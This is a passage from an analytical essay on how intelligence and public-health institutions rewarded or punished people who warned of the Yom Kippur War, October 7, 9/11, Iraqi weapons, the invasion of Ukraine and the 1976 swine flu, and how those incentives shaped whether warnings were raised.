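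Insiders praised Zeira as the one general who had stayed calm, according to *How onetime rising star Eli Zeira's successive miscalculations cost his country* (2025), which The Times of Israel published after his death. Dayan and Elazar became reluctant to challenge his analysis. But after hearing Zeira lecture, paratroop commander Danny Matt told another officer that he would have preferred an intelligence chief "less certain about things".

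After the war, it emerged that Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, had intended to attack in May. His Syrian ally, Hafez Assad, had asked him to wait because the Syrian army needed a few months to absorb anti-aircraft missiles and tanks that the Soviet Union had agreed to supply. Zeira was therefore right that there would be no war in May, but wrong about why. Blue-White was a false alarm, but it was a justified response to a real plan. On this account, Israel's preparations played no part in the delay, so Blue-White did not avert an attack.

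Estimates of the alert's cost vary, but a commonly quoted figure is about $10 million. If being ready for war would have saved Israel even $1 billion, preparing was worth the cost as long as the chance of war was above 1%. The fact that no war came that May could not show that the chance had been lower.

The outcome also could not show that Zeira was a good judge of Egypt, so giving him credit simply because no attack came was outcome bias in his favour. An intelligence chief with perfect foresight would have said in the spring that there would be no war in May, but so would a chief who said the same thing every time, whatever the evidence. Zeira's colleagues could not tell from the result which kind of chief they had. They could have learned more by asking what evidence he had that the Egyptians thought themselves unready, and why Egypt had stood down.

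This kind of credit also affects which warnings a chief will pass on. Suppose that he gains one point of standing if he dismisses a warning and nothing happens, loses ten if he dismisses it and war comes, and keeps the same standing if he endorses it. At a 5% chance of war, he gains 0.45 points on average by dismissing the warning (0.95 − 0.5), and he continues to benefit from dismissing it until the chance of war reaches about 9%. If endorsing a false alarm would also lower his standing by making him look nervous, he has even more reason to dismiss the warning.

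### October 1973

In late September, Egypt announced a military exercise along the Suez Canal for the first week of October. Large convoys arrived every night, and the noise of heavy equipment kept Israeli soldiers across the canal awake. On 25 September, King Hussein of Jordan flew to Israel to tell the prime minister, Golda Meir, that Egypt and Syria were planning a joint attack. Foreign intelligence sources had already given Israel 11 warnings of war that month. Zeira still thought war unlikely and opposed calling up the reserves, who made up most of Israel's army.

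Some of his subordinates disagreed. Binyamin Siman-Tov, a lieutenant in the intelligence branch of Southern Command, wrote two reports in the first days of October arguing that the Egyptian exercise might be cover for an attack. His superior, David Gedalia, did not pass them on.

By 5 October, the day before the war, five of the six senior analysts who covered Egypt and Syria had also come to think that war was either certain or highly likely. Aman's official estimate still missed the danger. The review it sent out that day listed many signs that Egypt and Syria had finished preparing to attack, but Aman concluded in paragraph 40 that the probability of Egypt resuming the fighting was low. The generals and ministers who received the review had only this one estimate and did not know how many analysts disagreed with it.

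According to Shmuel Even in INSS's *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War* (2019), Elazar put the regular army on high alert on 5 October and reinforced the front lines, although Zeira had told him that war was extremely unlikely. Elazar evidently understood that even an unlikely war could justify precautions. But he and Dayan did not properly assess the risk that the regular army would struggle to hold out until the reserves arrived. The next morning, Dayan and Meir rejected his proposal for a pre-emptive air strike because of the diplomatic risk. Egypt and Syria attacked at 1:50 that afternoon and broke through Israel's thinly manned front lines.

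The larger effect of Blue-White, the spring alert, seems to have been that people trusted Zeira more. They remembered that he had been calm in the spring, and gave too much weight to his being calm again in the autumn. A cry-wolf effect, with the spring alert leading people to ignore the autumn one, is only part of the explanation, because Elazar was still willing to raise the alarm in October.

### Whom the Agranat Commission removed

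A government-appointed commission of inquiry, led by Supreme Court president Shimon Agranat, published its first findings in April 1974. It recommended dismissing Elazar, Zeira and Zeira's deputy, Aryeh Shalev, who ran the research division. It also recommended suspending Shmuel Gonen, the head of Southern Command, and removing Yona Bandman, the head of the Egyptian desk, and Gedalia, who had held back Siman-Tov's reports, from intelligence work. It cleared Meir and Dayan of direct responsibility, which angered the public, and Meir resigned within days.

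Zeira's reasoning was already poor in the summer of 1973, but he faced no consequences for it until thousands of people had died. Gedalia's case is a little more encouraging, because Siman-Tov had put his warning in writing and the commission could see who had stopped it.

But an ambitious officer would have had trouble drawing a simple lesson from the removals. Elazar lost his job too, although he had taken warnings more seriously than Zeira, his intelligence chief. He had prepared for war in May and raised the alert on 5 October, both times against Zeira's advice. The commission may still have been right about him, because he had made serious mistakes of his own about what the regular army could withstand.

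### A captured plan and a mock kibbutz

In 2018 Aman learned of a plan by Hamas, the Palestinian group that ruled Gaza, to invade Israel and attack the towns and bases near the border. The army called the plan Jericho Wall. Aman obtained a more detailed version in May 2022, but the army's Operations Directorate discussed it only twice that year, according to Ynet's *'Jericho Wall'*. Southern Command's most extreme scenario had only several dozen attackers crossing the border at six to eight points. Herzi Halevi, who became chief of staff in January 2023, says nobody told him about the plan until after the attack.

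V., a non-commissioned officer who specialised in Hamas, took it more seriously. She worked in Unit 8200, the part of Aman that intercepts communications. On 6 July 2023 she emailed colleagues about an exercise that two companies of Hamas's elite Nukhba force had held in late May. The companies had practised shooting down aircraft, storming an army base and killing everybody in it, and capturing a mock kibbutz, where they raised flags over the synagogue. Three days later, another non-commissioned officer reported that other Hamas brigades had held exercises too, each with its own target.

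According to a report by the Israeli broadcaster N12, relayed by The Jerusalem Post, a senior intelligence officer then praised the work but called the scenario "completely imaginary", and said they needed to separate what Hamas was doing for show from what was realistic. V. replied that she firmly rejected this and thought the scenario very probable, mainly because Hamas had the capabilities to carry it out. She also warned that the plan might have no timetable, so intelligence officers could not count on further notice before an attack. At least one colleague backed her in writing.

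Shortly before the attack, V. emailed another warning to the Gaza Division's intelligence officer and others. *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024) quotes the email, in which she compared her message to a blast on the shofar, the ram's horn of the Bible, "because the sword is coming". The intelligence officer told her that a raid was unlikely and put off discussing it until after the festival of Sukkot, according to The Jerusalem Post's *High Court clears publication of identity of Gaza Division intelligence officer*. On 7 October, the morning after Sukkot ended, Hamas attacked and killed more than 1,200 people.

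V. based her warning on a captured plan, several exercises that matched it and an argument about Hamas's capabilities, so it would have been justified even if no attack had come. Investigators later concluded that Hamas had come close to carrying out the plan at least twice before, around the spring holidays of 2022 and 2023, as Ynet reports. Aman did not notice at the time. Officers who believed that Hamas did not want a war would have seemed right both times, as Zeira had in May 1973. Hamas could easily have held back again. V. would then have had a false alarm on her record, and the officer who called her scenario imaginary might have gained a reputation for good judgement.

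On the other hand, we know about V. because she was right. There is no public count of the other junior analysts who sent worried emails about attacks that never came. Her superiors had to decide which warnings to believe without knowing what would happen. A plan without a timetable was especially awkward for them, because responding to it might have meant keeping extra troops at the border for years. Even so, they could have sent a few more companies of soldiers over the holiday without fully believing her. That would have been worthwhile even if an attack was much less likely than she estimated.

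### Threats to the border observers

Soldiers also watched the fence through cameras, and many of these observers, most of them young women, died in the attack. Survivors told Israeli television that for months they had reported training and other unusual activity near the border. Strangers had taken the place of farmers who used to come every day. Some of the observers took their concerns to a senior commander. The Jerusalem Post quotes his alleged reply: "I don't want to hear about this nonsense again." He allegedly added that they would stand trial if they kept bothering him.

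This would be the clearest case of a penalty for warning in either episode, but it rests on the observers' testimony. The army did not confirm or deny it at the time and said it would investigate after the war. If the account is true, the observers were threatened with punishment for persisting, so even a correct warning could have led to court.

*Israeli Intelligence Misses Again* (Harding, 2024) also reports an account from army sources that is less flattering to junior staff. Unit 8200 had written a detailed report on Hamas's training, including a plan to take 200 to 250 hostages (Hamas took 251). According to these sources, the unit drew no clear conclusions from the report and did not send it to the most senior officials. A junior intelligence officer in the Gaza Division found it on 1 October and saw that it mattered, but discussed it only with people even more junior. The officer may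 have been afraid of looking foolish, or may have seen no urgency.

### Who has paid for October 7

Aharon Haliva, the head of Aman, accepted full responsibility in a letter ten days after the attack and resigned in April 2024. Halevi stepped down as chief of staff in March 2025. In November 2025 his successor, Eyal Zamir, held several other commanders responsible and ordered measures against them. One was Lieutenant Colonel Aryeh Amidror, the Gaza Division's former intelligence officer, who, according to The Jerusalem Post, wrote the "completely imaginary" reply.

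Amidror went to court to stop the army from ending his career. Ben Kimon (2026) reports in *IDF formally dismisses Gaza Division intelligence officer over failures* that the judges rejected his petition in June 2026, ruling that the army had acted lawfully and with full authority. The army dismissed him on 17 September, though he could still appeal to Zamir. According to Ganot's Hebrew report for Ynet of 1 October, a committee that reviewed the army's own investigations had found that the Gaza Division failed to pursue the Jericho Wall plan. Swan (2026), in *IDF dismisses Gaza Division intelligence officer over October 7 failures*, reports an allegation against Amidror himself, that he brushed aside signs reported by the observers at the Nahal Oz base.

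Amidror gives a quite different account in court papers described by Ganot (2026), in *'Targeted killing'*. He says that V. analysed Hamas's exercises on his instruction, and that the email was an early reaction, sent before her full analysis had gone out. He also quotes later messages that he says the army left out, including one in which he wrote that there was "quite a lot of gold here to mine".

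The N12 account supports him a little, since the officer who called the scenario imaginary also praised the work. His own account is harder to reconcile with the report that he put off V.'s last warning until after the holiday. An officer can also be interested in an analysis without preparing for what it predicts.

Amidror also claims the army singled him out. His petition calls him the only commander "paying a real price, in the form of lost rights". His lawyers say others held responsible kept their full pensions, and officers in comparable posts stayed in the army or won promotion. The court rejected his case, but a lawful dismissal can still be harsher than what others received for similar mistakes. It is hard to judge whether he is right without a list of what each person lost. A fair comparison would also have to include the officers above him who knew of the plan and did little about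 it.

V. had to wait almost as long for recognition. On 4 October 2026, Zamir gave her an award and praised her "intellectual courage and professionalism" (Kempinski, 2026, *IDF honors Unit 8200 officer who warned before Oct. 7*). He said the army must not allow "people-pleasing discourse" or the suppression of critical thinking. This is a good message for a chief of staff to send, but V. received the award after the worst attack in Israel's history had proved her right. A junior analyst can learn very little from the award about how the army would treat her if she made an equally good case and no attack followed.

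A committee under a retired general, Roni Numa, has been examining how the army handled Jericho Wall, but it can investigate only the military. Arutz Sheva's Hebrew report on the intelligence failure (2026) shows that the committee was still at work in July 2026. Benjamin Netanyahu, prime minister during the attack, long opposed a state commission with wider powers. On 25 November 2026, a newly elected parliament voted 65 to 50 to advance a bill to create one, according to Al-Monitor's *Israeli lawmakers advance October 7 inquiry opposed by Netanyahu* (2026). The bill must pass three more votes to become law.

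### Fear or a fixed belief

Fear for careers may not be the main reason these warnings failed. In 1973 Zeira and others relied on a theory that became known in Israel as "the Concept". It held that Egypt would not go to war until it had weapons that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. In 2023 the prevailing theory was that Hamas was content to govern Gaza and could not mount a large invasion. Hanauer and Connell put much of the blame on leaders who would not question this belief, and both they and Harding see a repeat of 1973. An officer who is sure that an invasion is impossible will read an invasion exercise as a show to raise morale, whatever his career incentives.

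Much of the evidence from 2023 supports this. Fear did not stop V. from warning repeatedly, colleagues agreed with her, and her concerns reportedly reached the commander of Unit 8200. In reply she got an argument, though a bad one, about what Hamas was capable of. In the weeks before the attack, the army even set up "red teams" to challenge the main assumptions about Hamas. At the end of September they largely agreed that its leader was pragmatic and did not want to escalate. Because they had been asked to disagree, they had less reason than most to fear doing so, which suggests that they really believed it.

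The belief explains less about October 1973, because most of the senior analysts had abandoned it by the end. Zeira still held it, and the official estimate reflected his view rather than theirs. Hanauer and Connell find that Aman had a similar problem in 2023, with few formal ways to bring dissent into its assessments and a rigid hierarchy in which officers stifled dissenting views, especially those of women.

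Fear could also have silenced people whom an inquiry would struggle to find. V. thought an attack very probable, and someone that confident will warn even if she expects to suffer for a false alarm. With the penalties in the engineer's example, an officer who privately put the chance at 10% would have stayed silent, even though a 10% chance easily justifies more troops. Witnesses told the Numa committee that only two or three junior non-commissioned officers had insisted the plan was actionable. Others may not have taken the plan seriously, or they may have had weaker suspicions and kept them to themselves. Anonymous estimates from before the attack would show which is true, but there is no sign that anyone collected them.

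So lower penalties for false alarms would probably have made little difference to V., who had already told almost everyone she could reach. But they might have encouraged people with smaller doubts to speak up. A commander who heard from a dozen officers who each put the risk at 10% would have found it harder to dismiss V. as a lone voice with a vivid imagination.

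## American intelligence on the September 11 attacks, Iraq and Ukraine

Over about twenty years, American intelligence agencies missed the September 11 attacks, raised a false alarm about Iraqi nuclear weapons and correctly warned that Russia would invade Ukraine. George Tenet ran the CIA during the first two episodes, and much the same system dealt with the people who made each mistake.

### The board that never met

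In 2002 Congress asked the CIA's inspector general whether any officers should be rewarded for their work before September 11, or held accountable for doing it badly. The CIA Office of Inspector General's *OIG Report on CIA Accountability With Respect to the 9/11 Attacks* (2005) found no misconduct and no single error that had let the attacks happen. But the review team thought some officers had fallen short of the agency's standard of reasonable skill and diligence, and recommended that the director appoint a board of outsiders to judge them. It proposed no new awards, because the officers who had done well had already received them.

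Between January and March 2000, 50 to 60 people read at least one of six cables about the travels of two future September 11 hijackers, Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar. By March, CIA officers had information that one had an American visa and that the other had flown to Los Angeles. Nobody put the two men on the State Department's watchlist until late August 2001. An FBI officer working at the CIA drafted a message to the FBI in January 2000, but it never went out, apparently because it was in the wrong format or needed editing.

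Each of the many readers could assume that somebody else had passed the information on, and it would have been unfair to blame one of them when all had stayed silent. The team therefore wanted the board to look mainly at managers, including the heads of the CIA's Counterterrorist Center, who were responsible for the watchlisting. It also named Tenet, who had warned about al-Qaeda for years. In December 1998 he wrote "We are at war" in a memorandum that called for sparing no resources. But he never made sure that anyone produced a plan to match, and the team wanted the board to review his failure to settle a dispute between the CIA and the National Security Agency.

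As a congressman, Porter Goss had been among those who asked for the review, but by the time it was finished he was CIA director, and he refused to appoint the board. In *Statement on CIA Office of the Inspector General Report*, Goss (2005) described the officers as "stars" who had taken on hard jobs with too little money and too few staff. About half had retired, and he thought singling them out "would send the wrong message to our junior officers about taking risks". His successor, Michael Hayden, let the decision stand. In *CIA Director's Statement on the Release of the 9/11 IG Report*, Hayden (2007) made clear that he would not have published even the summary if Congress had not required it by law.

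Goss had some reason to worry about outcome bias. Tenet (2007), in *Statement of George J. Tenet*, pointed out that only weeks before the attacks the same inspector general's office had called the Counterterrorist Center "a well-managed component". The first review may have been too generous, or the attacks may have made the second too harsh. But a board could have considered this and cleared everyone. The argument about risk is also a better defence of an officer who tries a dangerous operation than of one who doesn't forward a cable.

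In the engineer's formula, the chance of being traced (v) was high, because investigators could see who had read the cables. This had little effect, because the penalty for a miss (m) was close to zero, at least in formal discipline.

### The aluminium tubes

The agencies had missed a danger in a different way in Iraq. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that the country had been much closer to a nuclear bomb than even the most pessimistic estimates had suggested. So when the agencies learned in early 2001 that Iraq planned to buy 60,000 tubes of very strong aluminium, they were inclined to suspect a nuclear weapons programme. Such tubes could in principle serve as the spinning part of a centrifuge, which enriches uranium for a bomb by spinning uranium gas at great speed. A new CIA analyst concluded that the tubes had little other use.

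The Energy Department, which builds centrifuges, objected the next day, according to *How the White House Embraced Disputed Arms Intelligence* (Barstow, Broad and Gerth, 2004). Its experts thought the tubes were too narrow, too heavy and too long. The walls were three times too thick, and the coating could react badly with uranium gas. Iraq's earlier centrifuges had used tubes that were nearly twice as wide and made of better materials. Iraq would have needed up to 16,000 centrifuges made with the new tubes to produce one bomb a year, and it had never built more than a dozen prototypes.

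Within weeks the Energy Department also had a better explanation for the tubes. Iraq had for years made small artillery rockets from tubes of the same alloy, 900 millimetres long and 81 millimetres in diameter, with walls 3.3 millimetres thick. The newly ordered tubes had exactly the same dimensions. The State Department's intelligence bureau agreed with the Energy Department, and one of the bureau's directors, Greg Thielmann, recalled that the CIA analyst was "very convinced, but not very convincing".

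Two analysts at the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, which specialises in conventional weapons, supported the CIA. They concluded in September 2002 that the tubes were "highly unlikely" to be for rockets, because the alloy was too strong and the specifications too precise. Brookings' *Technical Difficulties* describes the centre's chart, which compared the tubes with two American rockets, the Mark-40 and Mark-66. Iraq's own rocket would have been the more useful comparison, but the analysts later said they had not known its dimensions. CBS News' *Intel Failures Analysts Rewarded* notes that international inspectors had published details of that rocket in 1996, as had the Energy Department in 2001.

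The agencies settled the dispute over the tubes by something close to a vote. Roughly ten of them had one vote each on the official estimate of October 2002, according to *Iraq's Aluminum Tubes* (Albright, 2003). The CIA won, although Energy and State dissented and most of the agencies voting knew little about centrifuges. A standing committee of nuclear experts could have examined the tubes but never did. The Energy Department dissented only in part. It rejected the tubes as evidence but accepted, on much weaker evidence, that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. One of its analysts later said that the department had not wanted to deny this just before a war.

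After the invasion, investigators concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had wanted the tubes for rockets.

### What the commission found wrong with the method

A presidential commission reported on the failure in March 2005. It called the Army centre's work on the tubes a "gross failure", mainly because the analysts had been wrong about the alloy's use in rockets, which they could have looked up. Fourteen countries used the same alloy in rockets. A CIA officer had suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied, but the agency turned the idea down because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges.

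The commission also found that analysts had dismissed evidence for rockets as an Iraqi cover story. Suppose an analyst is 80% sure that the tubes are for centrifuges, which is odds of 4 to 1. She then learns that they exactly match an Iraqi rocket. If such a match is 20 times as likely when the tubes are for rockets, the odds fall to 4 to 20, and she should be about 17% sure. But if she thinks Iraq would have arranged the match anyway to deceive her, the match is equally likely in both cases, and she stays at 80% however much evidence for rockets she explains this way.

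The CIA already taught its analysts to guard against this. Davis (2002), a researcher at the agency's centre for analysts, wrote in September 2002 that testing key assumptions was now standard doctrine. The agency had adopted it after wrongly assuming in 1990 that Iraq was too exhausted by its war with Iran to invade Kuwait. But Davis also described a 1998 commission under Donald Rumsfeld that criticised analysts for paying too little attention to deception. Analysts who had absorbed that criticism may have been too quick to see a cover story. If so, this was accountability ping-pong, in which correcting one error encourages the opposite one.

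The fear that Saddam Hussein still wanted a bomb was reasonable, but the claim about the tubes was careless. Even a 17% chance would have been worth investigating, and inspections cost far less than an invasion. International inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002 and agreed with the Department of Energy that the tubes were probably for rockets.

### Three years of awards

In May 2005 The Washington Post reported that the two Army analysts had received job performance awards in each of the previous three years. The Pentagon replied that the awards recognised the analysts' overall work in each year, and that it encouraged supervisors to reward people on that basis. Dawn reported that some current and former officials instead saw the awards as a sign that the administration would not hold anyone accountable for mistakes about Iraq.

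The Pentagon's explanation is plausible. The tubes were presumably only part of the analysts' work, and the awards may have been routine. Joyner, in *Analysts Behind Iraq Intelligence Given Awards*, remarked that most civil servants get a good evaluation and a bonus every year, though a reader who had worked for the Army Corps of Engineers replied that this had not been his experience. If four in five staff received an award each year at random, about half would receive one three years in a row. But at least one award presumably came after investigators had failed to find any centrifuges, and it might have been reasonable to withhold the analysts' bonus that year for a single serious error.

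The administration wanted evidence against Iraq, but the awards do not show that this protected the two men. The officers who missed September 11 also escaped formal discipline, although their mistake suited nobody. American intelligence may simply have been reluctant to punish individuals for errors of any kind. The commission had no mandate to assign personal blame, and instead suggested that the government consider reorganising the Army centre and two other organisations. To find out whether analysts are treated more leniently when a false alarm suits their superiors, one would need to know what happened to those who raised false alarms that their superiors did not want to hear.

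### What happened to people who disagreed

There is better evidence that people whose dissent was unwelcome were treated badly. Albright reports that the administration tried to discredit the experts who doubted the centrifuge theory, and that several government analysts said they were under pressure not to speak publicly. When the secretary of state, Colin Powell, presented the case against Iraq to the UN Security Council in February 2003, he attributed the rocket explanation to "Other experts, and the Iraqis themselves". The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Evidence on Iraq’s Aluminum Tubes Misrepresented* reports that experts at the Energy Department took this as an insult. It is unclear whether the dispute affected their later careers.

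Two CIA analysts who challenged other claims about Iraq after the invasion fared worse. One had investigated "Curveball", an Iraqi defector who was the main source for the claim that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. In late 2003 he argued that Curveball had lied. The Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’* recounts that his director "read the riot act" to him and accused him of "making waves", and that he eventually had to leave the office. A colleague who wanted the agency to reassess its claims about chemical weapons was also "told to leave". The CIA withdrew Curveball's reports in May 2004.

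The Carnegie Endowment (2005) saw this as managers protecting an assessment that the White House had relied on. The commission blamed bad management, and found no case of political pressure changing an analyst's judgement. In a CIA staff survey of April 2004, 17% of analysts at the weapons centre where the two had worked said that managers with strong views made it hard to publish opposing ones. The figure was 23% across the CIA's whole analysis directorate, so the problem was not specific to Iraq. However, the manager's motive makes little difference to an analyst deciding whether to speak up.

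In the engineer's formula, f, the penalty for a false alarm, is a fixed number. These cases suggest that the penalty may depend on who wants to hear the warning, and that telling managers that an alarm they have already endorsed is false can be riskier than raising the alarm.

### Ukraine and the memory of Iraq

The mistake about Iraq also made later warnings harder to believe. On 3 February 2022 the State Department said that Russia was planning to film a fake Ukrainian attack as a pretext for war, but it did not publish the intelligence behind this claim. Matt Lee, a reporter for the Associated Press, asked for evidence and brought up the weapons that Iraq had turned out not to have.

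Two weeks later the secretary of state, Antony Blinken, spoke at the Security Council, where Powell had made the case against Iraq. He acknowledged that some people doubted the warning because earlier intelligence had proved wrong. He described how he expected an attack to unfold in the coming days, beginning with an invented pretext. He said the United States would gladly accept the criticism if Russia did not invade, but Russia invaded a week later.

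Everybody could soon check a warning that named a time window, unlike a claim about hidden laboratories. Naming one also left the Americans open to ridicule. News reports had mentioned 16 February as a possible date, and Russian officials mocked the warnings when the day passed quietly. If publication had persuaded Russia to call off the attack, the warning would have succeeded but looked like another false alarm, as over Iraq. It was therefore sensible of Blinken to promise in advance to accept criticism. The Americans' openness only partly answered the doubts, which lasted until the invasion.

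The agencies were right that Russia would invade Ukraine, but The Cipher Brief's *What Analysts Missed Before Russia’s Invasion and What They’re Still Missing* criticises analysts for overrating Russia's strength and underrating Ukraine's. On this view, they were wrong about how the war would go. Ikani (2026) argues in *Heed the warning* that it is often a mistake to call a whole warning a success or a failure, because parts of the system can work while others break down.

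### Who pays for acting on a warning

Governments were also slow to respond. In a 2026 article for The Cipher Brief, a former Defense Intelligence Agency officer who now runs intelligence for a large company notes that the heaviest sanctions and most of the lethal aid came only after Russian troops had crossed the border. He blames this partly on incentives, because an official who acts on a false alarm visibly loses political capital and reputation, while one who ignores a correct warning shares the blame with colleagues and predecessors, and most of it falls on the institution. He also thinks that officials often don't know how to use a probability, and that nobody has the job of turning a warning into a decision.

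This is a practitioner's opinion, and he offers no data on what happened to officials who made either mistake. His examples are warnings that came true, so they cannot show how often officials were right to wait. He produces intelligence, so he may also be inclined to blame the people who receive it.

The aftermath of September 11 fits his account of inaction well. Dozens of people read the cables, investigators found fault with the system as well as with managers, and two CIA directors declined to have individuals judged. But individuals are sometimes held responsible, as in Israel, where commanders lost their jobs after both the 1973 and 2023 attacks.

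Iraq, which he does not mention, fits his view less well. The United States acted on a false alarm, with enormous losses, yet the blame was spread across most of the intelligence agencies, much as he says happens after a failure to act. The two Army analysts kept getting awards. Tenet and two other senior CIA officials involved in the Curveball affair did leave in 2004, but that does not show that they were punished for the mistake. An official may be fairly safe acting on a false alarm if most of his colleagues believed it and his superiors wanted to act, but he is in much more danger if he acts alone.

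The warning that Russia would invade Ukraine was correct, so this case is not evidence of what happens to people who act on a false alarm. Governments may have responded slowly because they feared blame, but they also had other reasons to wait. Sanctions can deter an invasion only if the other side expects to avoid them by not invading, and some leaders worried that sending weapons would provoke Russia.

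The author's company took his team's warning seriously and moved people before the invasion. He presents this as proof that organisations can act in time, but it may equally reflect how little a company loses by moving some staff for a few weeks if no war comes. Such a company should therefore have a far lower threshold for acting on a warning than a government deciding on sanctions.

His main remedy, which would help in either case, is for leaders to defend subordinates who acted prudently on sound intelligence, even when the worst does not happen. Because the intelligence must be sound, this would protect someone who prepared for an invasion of Ukraine that never came, but not an analyst who failed to look up the size of an Iraqi rocket.

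## Public health officials: swine flu, Ebola and COVID-19

Health officials who warn of an epidemic usually also have to recommend a response, which can itself do harm. In 1976 the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a pandemic that never came. The official who had proposed the programme lost his job soon after it ended.

### The virus at Fort Dix

In January 1976, recruits at Fort Dix, an army training camp in New Jersey, began falling ill with flu. One of them refused to go to hospital, went on an overnight hike and died. On 12 February the government's Center for Disease Control (CDC) found that he and three others had swine flu. Scientists believed that a similar virus had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 500,000 Americans, and had since circulated mainly in pigs. Almost nobody under 50 would have had antibodies against it.

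*The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), an official study based on interviews with many of the people involved, gives the fullest account of what happened next. By March, investigators had found 13 sick men and signs that up to 500 recruits had caught the virus. They had found no spread between people anywhere else in the world. Six weeks without such a finding gave little reassurance, because flu can disappear in spring and return in autumn, and no laboratory test could show how deadly this virus would be.

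On 10 March the CDC's director, David Sencer, brought the evidence to a committee of outside vaccine experts. Most of them seem to have privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, though the virologist Edwin Kilbourne thought one very likely. They told Neustadt and Fineberg these figures two years later, but none gave a number at the meeting. They regarded such estimates as personal judgement, not science.

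Sencer's staff expected blame whatever they did. If a pandemic came, people would be angry about shortages and about shots that didn't seem to work. If it didn't, one of them recalled thinking, "we'd be charged with wasting public money" and with crying wolf. They supported a warning anyway because preventing disease was their profession, and that motive apparently outweighed their fear of a false alarm.

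### What the president heard

In a memorandum dated 13 March, Sencer described a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu, mentioned 1918 in his list of facts and recommended spending $134 million to offer a vaccine to the whole population. He also gave a good short argument for a low warning threshold: "The Administration can tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness."

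Two days later the health secretary, David Mathews, asked for the probability. James Dickson, a senior official in his department, replied, "Unknown." Mathews reasoned that the chance must be above zero, and that no politician could later tell voters he had ignored a danger because the chance was only 2% or 5%. That morning he wrote to the budget director that the virus was projected to kill a million Americans in 1976.

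In five days, the warning had changed from a possible and probably mild pandemic to a certain catastrophe, partly because people had merged the question of whether the virus would spread with whether it would be as deadly as the 1918 flu. If the chance of it spreading was 2%, and the chance of it being that deadly if it spread was also 2%, the chance of another 1918 was 1 in 2,500. If both were 20%, it was 1 in 25. Either risk might have justified doing something, but Mathews wrote as if the catastrophe were certain.

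President Gerald Ford also heard that a pandemic was possible and its probability unknown. Theodore Cooper, the government's top health official, refused to estimate the probability, except once, when he offered "one to 99". On 24 March Ford gathered scientists including Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, the inventors of the two polio vaccines, and asked for a show of hands. Every hand went up. He asked for objections and, after a long silence, offered to hear doubts in private. One of the experts later regretted not telling him that vaccination should wait until the threat was clearly real.

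Several participants thought that Ford had already decided and that they were there for show. CBS News reported that evening that some doctors and health officials considered the programme premature but were afraid to say so in public. Here the people who kept quiet were those who thought the official warning was exaggerated, much like the CIA analysts who doubted the claims about Iraq.

### Making the vaccine and using it

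Manufacturers grow flu vaccine in hens' eggs, and in March they were about to give up their special flocks, so the government had about two weeks to decide whether to make a swine flu vaccine. It had no such deadline for deciding whether to vaccinate people. Sencer's memorandum treated the two as a single "go or no go" decision, and Neustadt and Fineberg regard this as a central mistake.

Making the vaccine is easy to defend. The fairly mild 1968 pandemic killed about 34,000 Americans, so a 10% chance of another like it meant 3,400 expected deaths. If a vaccine prevented half of them, the $100 million that Sencer wanted for vaccine would have cost about $59,000 per death prevented. At a 2% chance, it would have cost about $294,000, which was a lot of money in 1976 but not absurd. These estimates leave out any chance of a pandemic worse than the one in 1968.

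Using the vaccine is harder to defend because injections, unlike stored vaccine, can harm healthy people. Russell Alexander, a member of the expert committee, asked what evidence would make them stop and store the vaccine instead, but nobody answered. Sencer's staff had already dismissed storage on medical grounds, because a shot takes two weeks to work and air travellers could spread the virus across the country in less time. A colleague had also raised how a miss would look, asking Sencer to imagine the reaction if people died while the vaccine sat in storage.

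Decades later, in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*, Kilbourne defended immediate vaccination as the best reading of the science available. Sencer was less sure. In *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006), he and J. Donald Millar, who had helped to run the programme, maintained that it is better to overreact than to underreact when lives are at stake, but called the decision to start vaccinating "worthy of serious question and debate". Both had reason to defend the programme, so the admission carries some weight.

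The refusal to give a probability made it harder to change course. Suppose officials had written down 10% in March, and had given a virus about to cause a pandemic a 75% chance of showing itself somewhere by October. Seven quiet months would then have cut their estimate to just under 3%. That might still have been high enough to go ahead, but they would have had to make the case again. Officials who describe a probability only as "unknown" have no estimate to lower when the evidence changes. Neustadt and Fineberg wrote that Ford was "stuck" for as long as Cooper told him that a pandemic remained possible.

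### The side effect and Sencer's removal

Vaccination began on 1 October. Within two weeks three elderly people in Pittsburgh had died after getting their shots at the same clinic, and nine states suspended the programme. Investigators found no link to the vaccine, and most of the states soon resumed vaccination.

In November a doctor in Minnesota reported that a patient had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, an occasionally fatal form of paralysis, after a flu shot. Denton Peterson, who ran the state's programme, called the CDC, but the doctor he spoke to showed no interest in a single case. Peterson searched the medical literature, found earlier reports of the same thing and called again when three more cases came in, one of them fatal. By then the CDC was hearing about cases elsewhere, and a survey of neurologists in 11 states suggested that vaccinated people were at greater risk. On 16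 December the government suspended the programme. Peterson's first warning rested on one patient and could easily have been a coincidence, but checking it took little effort.

By that time more than 40 million people had received the vaccine. Doctors had found one new case of swine flu that they could not trace directly to pigs. Early estimates put the risk of Guillain-Barré at about 1 in 105,000 vaccinated people and the risk of death at 1 in 2 million, which implies nearly 400 cases and about 20 deaths. *Vaccine Hesitancy*, a 2022 review, gives a similar figure of one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated.

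Jimmy Carter became president in January 1977, and his health secretary, Joseph Califano, wanted new people. He replaced Cooper almost automatically. On 4 February Califano's deputy privately told Sencer that he would be replaced too. The news leaked three days later, during a televised meeting about whether to resume some flu vaccinations. Califano took Sencer aside to talk in view of the whole room, and that evening he told reporters he wanted a director of his "own choosing". Most people who saw this assumed Califano had sacked Sencer on the spot over swine flu.

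Neustadt and Fineberg give three reasons for the decision. Sencer had run the CDC for more than ten years, the swine flu programme had made him less effective, and the change of government was a convenient time to replace him. They wrote their study for Califano, who had asked for lessons, not for someone to blame, so they may have been gentle about his motives. But their account fits the timing. The change of government was probably the main cause, and the programme's reputation made Sencer easy to replace.

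There is little sign that Califano punished Sencer for the warning itself. The worst complaints were about the results of vaccinating everybody at once, and Sencer could have given the same warning while asking only for a stockpile. Califano accepted most of the advice Sencer brought to the televised meeting. Sencer's career recovered, and he later became New York City's health commissioner.

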